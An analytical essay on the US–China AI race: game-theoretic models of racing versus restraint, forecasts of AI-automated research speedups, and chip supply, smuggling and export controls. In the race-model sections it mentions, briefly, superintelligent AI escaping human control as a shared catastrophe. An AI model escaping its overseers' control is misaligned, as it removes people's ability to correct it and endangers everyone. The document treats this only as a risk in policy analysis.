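In the basic model, only one team can win, and the race ends when it finishes. If the runner-up can get most of the benefits a few months later, it has less reason to take risks. Abraham and colleagues even consider it plausible that developers who come second could gain more than the leader by learning from its work. They also point out that the United States may be more focused on building the best models and China on putting AI to wide use, in which case the two countries are partly competing for different things.

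The race can slow a great deal if no lab can gain a lead. In Gan's model, immediate publication of every discovery would prevent any lab from getting ahead, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, which is a serious drawback for a government that wants to stay ahead of China.

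Competitors can race even when there is no final prize to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns more whenever its own AI improves and less whenever its rival's does. The firms may race indefinitely because each improvement is profitable. A long series of small gains can therefore put pressure on safety too, although no single gain would justify as large a risk as the chance of a decisive strategic advantage would.

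Assuming that a race has only one winner can also make it look safer than it is, because the losing team might continue its own project and cause a disaster later, even if the winner was careful.

### Does disaster strike everyone?

An AI that escapes human control threatens every country, whoever built it. Other accidents, such as a failure in a country's own power grid, would mostly harm the country responsible. Such accidents change the laggard's choice in the basic model, because the laggard has something to gain by waiting for the leader to fail. Suppose a disaster caused by the leader left the laggard with a value of 0.5 instead of 0. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.47.

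However, a developer has less reason to be careful if others bear the harm. This problem is worst when the developer gets most of the benefit from its own speed and everyone shares the harm, as in the scenarios.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say that the United States cannot risk slowing down usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither race. A promise to stop is not credible because each side would gain by breaking it.

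In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and prefers racing if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both sides prefer mutual restraint, so they need confidence in each other more than punishments.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

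In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm from the extra danger. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of coming first and expects 6. If one accelerates and raises its chance to 75%, it expects 8 minus the shared harm. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above 2.

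The outcome also depends on how soon the countries expect AGI. When Abraham and colleagues have the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as careful development brings large enough benefits in the meantime. Restraint is harder to sustain when AGI could arrive in the next round, because the countries have less future cooperation to lose.

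*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the probability of disaster to mark the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, because nobody loses if both hold back. But the more a country fears losing, the surer it has to be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

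Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, even though it regards human extinction as a worst-case outcome. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. Two countries that both want to stop could keep racing because each overestimates the chance that the other will go ahead.

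*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. Everyone suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so it cancels out when each side compares acting first with letting its rival act first. This reasoning is persuasive if a country is certain its rival will go ahead, but much weaker if the country's own restraint could lead the rival to stop.

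Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues so that a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and they compare the cost of a catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Their formulas give the following results when the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a lot:

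- If the two countries are level, they race when a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each country would pause even if the other kept racing.
- If one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it is much more willing to pause. But when a catastrophe costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe victory, the laggard races while the leader pauses.

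A lead can make restraint easier for the leader but harder for the laggard, who has a chance to overtake when the leader is cautious. Roussel and colleagues call this second effect subversion.

They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would move the countries toward a mutual pause. Their evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. It shows that concern has grown, but it is weak evidence that either government would accept a smaller lead.

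Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for firms. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, firms can sustain a safe pace and endless racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, the firms can end up either racing or keeping a safe pace, and a leader may be unable to change the outcome alone. In one of their examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down keeps racing because that gives it a payoff of 0.345, slightly more than the 0.340 it would get by first slowing to a safe pace until the rival catches up.

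The best argument for seeing the race as a stag hunt, in which each side does best if both cooperate, is that the military power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to defeat any military would be catastrophic if it escaped control. A rival might also start a war to prevent its development, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own democracy. Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be so powerful should take these dangers seriously.

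A government that expects a military advantage from AI but thinks a loss of control is very unlikely may still believe it faces a prisoner's dilemma. OpenBrain's leaders are in this position when they argue against China's treaty offer in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The danger in the story is high enough that both countries would be better off holding back, but only the Chinese side acts on it.

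## What a lead of a few months is worth once AI does AI research

In the basic racing model, the size of the lead never changes. In *AI 2027* it grows, because the leader's models speed up research more than the follower's do. The follower can fall further behind even if its human researchers are just as good.

### The AI R&D multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, defines the AI R&D multiplier as how many times faster the leading AI company improves its algorithms when it uses AI for that work than it would without AI. The comparison assumes that the company adds little compute in either case.

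| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 4 or 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human at every part of AI research, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpass the best human AI researchers | 250 | 95 years |
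| Superintelligence | Far surpass the best humans at every mental task | 2,000 | – |

The scenario uses a multiplier of 4 for the superhuman coder, while the supplement uses 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

With these multipliers, more than a century of human research fits into about a year. For example, the 19 years of human research that follow the superhuman researcher would take about nine months at a multiplier of 25 and one month at 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this period, and the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation is about four months. But even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

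The multipliers are educated guesses. A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Most of the remaining gain comes from using compute better. For instance, a company could give its best project all of its compute for a while, because the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess the size of several such gains, multiply them to get 5.8, and settle on 5.

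For the superhuman researcher, they first imagine that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. The company has no extra chips, so each person has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. Extrapolating from informal polls, one of which had six respondents, they estimate that this shortage would cut the gain to about 7-fold. They then add the benefits of having more workers and making everyone as good as the best, and subtract something because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which gives a 26-fold gain. They also try the method they used for the coder, listing the separate gains and multiplying them, but reject the result of 417 as too high.

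### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a leader is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at the pace of humans working without AI. AI multiplies the leader's pace of research by 10 and the follower's by 1.5. Over the next three months the leader makes 30 months of progress and the follower makes 4.5, so the gap grows to 6 + 30 − 4.5 = 31.5 months.

At its current speed, the follower would need 21 calendar months to reach the leader's present capability, compared with four at the start. If the follower's multiplier also rose to 10, it would need only a little over three months. The lead in calendar months can therefore stay about the same while the difference in capability grows fivefold. This is what the AI Futures Project means when it argues that a lead of a few months will translate into a huge gap once AI automates AI research.

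Pausing also gives up more of the lead. If the follower's multiplier is 3 and the leader stops for two months, the follower makes six months of progress and the original lead is gone. During the same pause, the follower would make three months of progress with a multiplier of 1.5, and 20 months with a multiplier of 10. A leader that wants to stop for safety work loses less ground if it does so before its rival's AI is good at research.

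Whether the leader can recover depends on why it was faster. If both companies went back to their old multipliers of 10 and 3, the leader would regain its six-month lead in less than four weeks. But a follower that has caught up also has better models, so its multiplier would no longer be 3. The leader can count on pulling ahead again only if it has some other advantage, such as more compute.

### What could keep the gap small

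Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this in their forecast, which is why the human-only times in the table keep growing. They assume that the world needs the equivalent of 10 years of research to automate an average AI company researcher and another 5 to match the best one, so the total grows by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the next step, to a superintelligent researcher, as twice as big, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the step to a superintelligent researcher would take 60 years instead of 19.

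Forecasters often describe this balance with a number called r. Each time the total research effort doubles, the productivity of AI researchers doubles r times. With an r of 2, doubling the effort makes them four times as productive. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4, or 2.3 in the slower case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models simple.

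Compute for experiments is a tighter limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a thousand times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best human, would speed up progress only 25-fold. The 2026 review finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute could stop an explosion. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the available data suggest that better software alone could not sustain an explosion. This shortage would slow the leader, but it would slow a follower with fewer chips even more.

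*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a related objection to the scenario's multipliers. Amdahl's law is a rule in computing that the slow parts of a job limit how much the whole job can speed up. If coding took 80% of research time and AI made it instant, research would go only five times as fast. A multiplier of 250 is possible only if the steps that AI cannot speed up took less than 0.4% of the original time. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to get around such limits by choosing experiments much better than people do. They think better choices alone could bring at least a thousandfold improvement. Their main evidence is how much human researchers differ from one another, which is weak evidence of how far AI can surpass the best of them.

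*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways AI can speed up research. AI can become more capable, taking over more kinds of tasks, or more efficient, doing more work with the same compute on the tasks it already handles. Efficiency gains are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do. But efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the model's runs, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. In the model, many copies of a weaker AI can substitute for a stronger one, so a follower with plenty of chips could partly make up for having weaker AI.

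Leaks also help the follower. Companies learn from each other's papers, try each other's models and hire each other's researchers, and the AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Stealing the weights helps even more because the follower also gets the leader's research speed. In the worked example, a follower that stole the leader's model and had as much compute would also run at 10, and the gap would stop growing. Strict security can slow the leader, since many researchers would quit if a company isolated them on a military base without phones. This may matter less after automation, when a company needs fewer people who know its secrets.

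Finally, it takes time to turn better software into factories and weapons. Even in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives in late 2027, robot production takes another year to reach a million a month. Scientists already use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the lab, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

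### How much AI speeds up research now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source for the doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic that changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues. The public case for it, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length, relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

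The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The pace of progress can also double for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration across the industry in April 2024, around the time that labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's recent doubling is measured from a period that began in March 2024, so it comes on top of most of that earlier jump. But the Washington think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's own benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. This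 may be because Epoch AI tests models the public can use, while METR also saw results for unreleased ones.

A doubling of overall progress implies a larger speedup in research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps:

- Part of all progress comes from compute, which AI has not accelerated. Algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
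- Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so the company needs four to nine times as much labor.
- Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to make researchers about 10 times as productive to keep up the pace.

The first of these figures, 2 to 3, is the one to compare with the multipliers in *AI 2027*. It would leave Anthropic short of the 4 or 5 that the scenario expects from a superhuman coder. The last figure is close to what Anthropic's employees report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. But these answers came from interviews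 and informal polls, and people may misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

Other methods give smaller numbers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

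METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment instead. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The result covers one well-defined task, and it compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

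OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rapid but uneven improvement in its AI agents. They complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The typical researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. People still supplied most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By OpenAI's own measure, cited in the same report, frontier progress since August 2025 has been only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024. The periods overlap, so this is a weak test, but it does not show that the pace of progress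 has doubled.

Speedups of this size widen a lead slowly. If the leader's multiplier is 2.5 and the follower's is 1.5, a six-month lead grows to nine months of progress after three months, compared with 31.5 months in the earlier example. The value of a lead therefore depends mostly on whether the multiplier keeps rising. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation, in which each speedup helps produce the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. IFP thinks full automation may only maintain the current rate of progress, because further discoveries will take so much more work.

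METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

### Would the lead be decisive?

Even an enormous lead in software gives a country a decisive strategic advantage only if the country can use that lead to overpower a nuclear-armed rival.

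The AI Futures Project expects that it could. At a multiplier of 2,000, one month of research is worth more than 160 years at the human pace. If a superintelligence were even a small fraction as fast at military research, the leader could have weapons that its rival did not know were possible. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security experts, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them, and the United States is now building a class of 12 that it plans to use for decades. Before the last of them first deployed, sensor science would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service.

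Instead of disarming its rival, the leader could use a temporary lead to sabotage the rival's AI project, as the United States does with cyberattacks in the slowdown ending. If that keeps the follower from building superintelligence, the leader has as much time as it wants to build factories and weapons. On this view, a six-month lead can decide the race because the leader has to use it only once.

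People who expect a slower change point to the difficulty of adopting a new technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military can absorb it. The first factories to adopt electricity only replaced their central source of power with it, and finding better uses took time. A country with superintelligence would still have to buy equipment, train people and persuade commanders to trust the results, though the superintelligence could help with all of these.

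The submarine example also supports the slower view. If military science moves at ten times its normal pace, a six-month lead gives the leader only five years of progress. The leader would then have to manufacture the sensors, place them across the oceans and test them against real submarines, and the rival might notice and respond.

Nuclear deterrence can also survive a large improvement in the attacker's technology. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 59% chance of destroying all five. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each one, it has a 5% chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to deal with missiles on land, and it could never rehearse the whole attack. A cautious government would probably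 not take that risk, although a government that expected to lose the race might.

Pruet and colleagues do not take a side, and nobody they interviewed was confident they could predict the outcome. The disagreement is partly about how fast AI research can go and partly about how quickly its results can change the physical world, and different evidence is relevant to each question.

The most useful sign about research speed would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its compute grew no faster than before. That would suggest that better AI researchers can overcome diminishing returns and the shortage of experiments. If companies automated most of their research and progress stayed at about twice the old rate, a lead of a few months would be worth roughly what it is today. Independent auditors such as METR could detect the difference if companies let them publish more of the evidence.

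Benchmark scores are much less informative about the physical world, because an AI can be superhuman at mathematics and coding while a shipyard still needs years to build a submarine. Better evidence would come from projects in which AI shortens the whole path from design to a working product, such as a new sensor or engine that goes into mass production in months instead of years. Another useful sign would be how quickly armed forces change their plans and purchases when better AI becomes available.

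If AI research speeds up greatly but industry does not, the country that is behind may see a decisive disadvantage coming while its nuclear forces still work. It would then have a strong reason to stop the leader and the means to threaten it.

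## Whether chips give the United States a lasting lead

The case for a lasting American lead rests mainly on chips, because AI research depends heavily on compute. The AI Futures Project made that case in a 2025 post, *Why America Wins*, replying to readers who thought *AI 2027* underestimated China.

The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and all other countries 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, found a similar split. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies, and US-led controls on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China made their compute about 60% more expensive. They could therefore buy less than a sixth as much compute as US companies, so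 China would not catch up by spending at that rate.

### From a fivefold advantage to a twofold one

Many companies share each country's chips, so a fivefold national advantage does not give the leading US company five times as much compute as its Chinese rival. In 2025 the AI Futures Project put Google's share of world compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. A country with fewer chips can make up for the shortage by pooling them in one project.

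The forecast assumes that China puts two-thirds of its compute into a single project, which gives that project 10% of the world total. American compute stays divided among projects, and the leading one has 15 to 20% of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

*AI 2040* assumes a larger American advantage. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of world compute, China has 8% and other countries have 12%, according to Forethought's critique of the plan, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The table repeats the calculation with these shares and the same degree of pooling.

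| | 2025 forecast | *AI 2040* before its deal |
|---|---|---|
| US share divided by Chinese share | 5 | 10 |
| Share of world compute in the Chinese project | 10% | 5.3% |
| Share of world compute in the leading US project | 15–20% | 15–20% |
| US project's compute divided by Chinese project's | 1.5–2 | 2.8–3.8 |
| Time the Chinese project needs to match the US project's present compute | 5–9 months | 14–17 months |

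The last row assumes that the Chinese project's compute grows as fast as worldwide chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a project with half as much compute as its rival is about nine months behind in compute. Better algorithms, stolen weights or copying could make its lag in capability shorter.

Even pooling every chip in China would give a Chinese project only 8% of the world's compute, about half as much as a US project with 15 to 20%. The United States could also pool its chips, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

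### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip passes through several companies, and some steps have only one or two capable suppliers.

A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits and writes the software that programmers use to run the chips. It then sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that almost all of the world's AI compute comes from a single foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the supply chain fragile.

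TSMC uses light to print the circuits onto silicon. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into each square millimeter. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has built machines that print with it.

The printed silicon does the arithmetic, but it sits idle if data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the data fast enough. Memory makers, chiefly in South Korea, stack thin memory chips, and thousands of tiny wires connect each stack to the silicon beside it. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large pieces of silicon with eight stacks of HBM in one package.

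The United States and its allies control the hardest of these steps, and Washington has gradually cut China off from them. It banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022 and of HBM in December 2024. It also restricts sales of advanced printing machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States, although a war over Taiwan would cut off American companies too.

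### What Chinese factories can produce

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the foundry SMIC manufactures a growing share of them. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's newest chips are rated about seven times as powerful as Huawei's. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

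Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use older ones and expose each layer of the chip several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced printing machines until after 2030.

The AI Futures Project expected this to be the main obstacle. In 2026 the tighter limit is memory, which the group had mentioned only in a footnote about costs. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the ban, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what is left in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year, only about 240,000 have Chinese HBM, and half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce around 1% as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. If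 it also smuggled in ten times that amount of HBM, it would reach only 11% in 2028.

These estimates depend on guesses about how fast Chinese memory makers will expand and how many of their chips will work, but moderate errors would not close the gap. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese memory.

Huawei competes better at running finished models, which often depends more on moving data quickly than on arithmetic. If its newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for each chip being weaker.

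Training on Huawei chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek optimized its next major model, V4, to run on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Yet in September 2026 Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers were still using Nvidia chips for training.

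Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. It has also raised the price of its newest chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components. The earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory, so it will probably improve Huawei's chips more than it increases their number.

### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

Chinese companies also use chips designed in the United States, some of which they bought legally. After the 2022 ban, Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections between chips, and Washington banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but can move data quickly. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before Washington restricted them in April 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all legal purchases at about 460,000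 H100-equivalents.

The AI Futures Project thought Washington would tighten export rules once it took the race more seriously, but at first Washington loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. In January the Commerce Department said it would review each application and limit exports to half the number of chips sold to US customers. The chips would pass through the United States, which would collect a 25% tariff. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection from the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicted that the policy could advance China's domestic compute by two to three years in 2026 alone.

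The Chinese government kept most of the chips out. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but the companies held off on buying after guidance from their government. It wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities.

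Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so these chips have about two-thirds of the processing power of Huawei's output for the year.

Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from this generation still reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. On November 17 the company announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for selling to China, had left as chief executive the week before.

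Smuggling has brought China at least as much compute as legal purchases have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and news investigations point to almost 300,000, which Epoch AI guesses covers about a quarter of the total. It checks the result against reporting on sellers inside China.

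In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Trade records also suggest diversion, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

*AI 2027* predicted the scale of chip smuggling well. In its scenario, China smuggles in 450,000 H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 were smuggled in during 2025. The AI Futures Project blamed weak enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, had a budget of only about $200 million, and one think tank's plan for better enforcement would have cost an additional $57 million.

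China's largest source of added compute may be rented chips, which *AI 2027* leaves out of its list of sources. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centers spread across Southeast Asia to serve them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents this way, with a possible range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

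ChinaTalk doubts that distant chips are useful for large training runs because of the delay in sending data. That objection seems weak because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so their distance from Beijing should matter little.

The US government moved to close this route on November 16, 2026. A new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license.

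If the rule worked completely, it would remove more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. It probably won't work completely, because exporters have to find out who ultimately owns each customer of a foreign data center, and a Chinese company can rent through intermediaries. The rule may also lead some companies to smuggle chips instead of renting them. Its effects should start to show in the first half of 2027.

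### How much compute China has

Recent estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled and rented ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe, measures the same chips by how much power they use.

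| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese ones | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| The same chips, measured by power use | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| All chips Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

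The first row is the closest match to the 2025 forecast. By that measure the United States has 72%, so the forecast of a stable share near 75% has held. China has about 10% instead of the forecast 15%, so the national advantage is about sevenfold instead of fivefold.

China's total is also close to the 3 million H100-equivalents that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2026, although its sources are different. Earlier in the year, ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million, but about a million of those are in other countries. China's share is lower than predicted partly because the rest of the world has bought chips so quickly. Nvidia's output for 2026 is larger than the world's stock at the end of 2025.

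The forecast that China would pool its compute has not come true so far. Several Chinese companies still compete for chips, and Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. xAI had about eight times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

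American compute is becoming more concentrated. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total but rents much of it to other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The compute gap between the leading American and Chinese projects is therefore probably much wider than the 1.5 to 2 times in the forecast. The Chinese government could narrow the gap by merging its companies' efforts, but it would start with less compute than the AI Futures Project assumed.

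Money is another constraint. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would struggle to match American spending even if Washington lifted every export control.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if growth continues, the largest AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. China has a strong energy base and plans its grid centrally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* concludes that the United States leads in power for data centers now but that China may be better placed to expand in the long run.

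The AI Futures Project did not expect electricity to hold back the United States by 2027 or 2028. A country needs power only for the chips it has, and US companies could probably find enough for theirs. This forecast has largely held so far. The biggest US technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and they build faster than companies in most other countries. But Carnegie calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming more serious obstacles.

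Cheap and plentiful power also makes inferior chips more useful. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's compute, but their chips account for 11.5% of the power it uses, so a unit of compute takes roughly two and a half times as much electricity in China as elsewhere. China has the power to run such chips on a large scale, which a country short of power could not do, but the extra power plants do little for its AI companies until it has enough chips.

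### Why a later intelligence explosion would favor China

The AI Futures Project's confidence in an American lead depended on an intelligence explosion happening in 2027 or 2028. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s. It thought that if export controls were enforced with only mediocre success, the American lead might shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s. Strict controls on equipment and components could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s.

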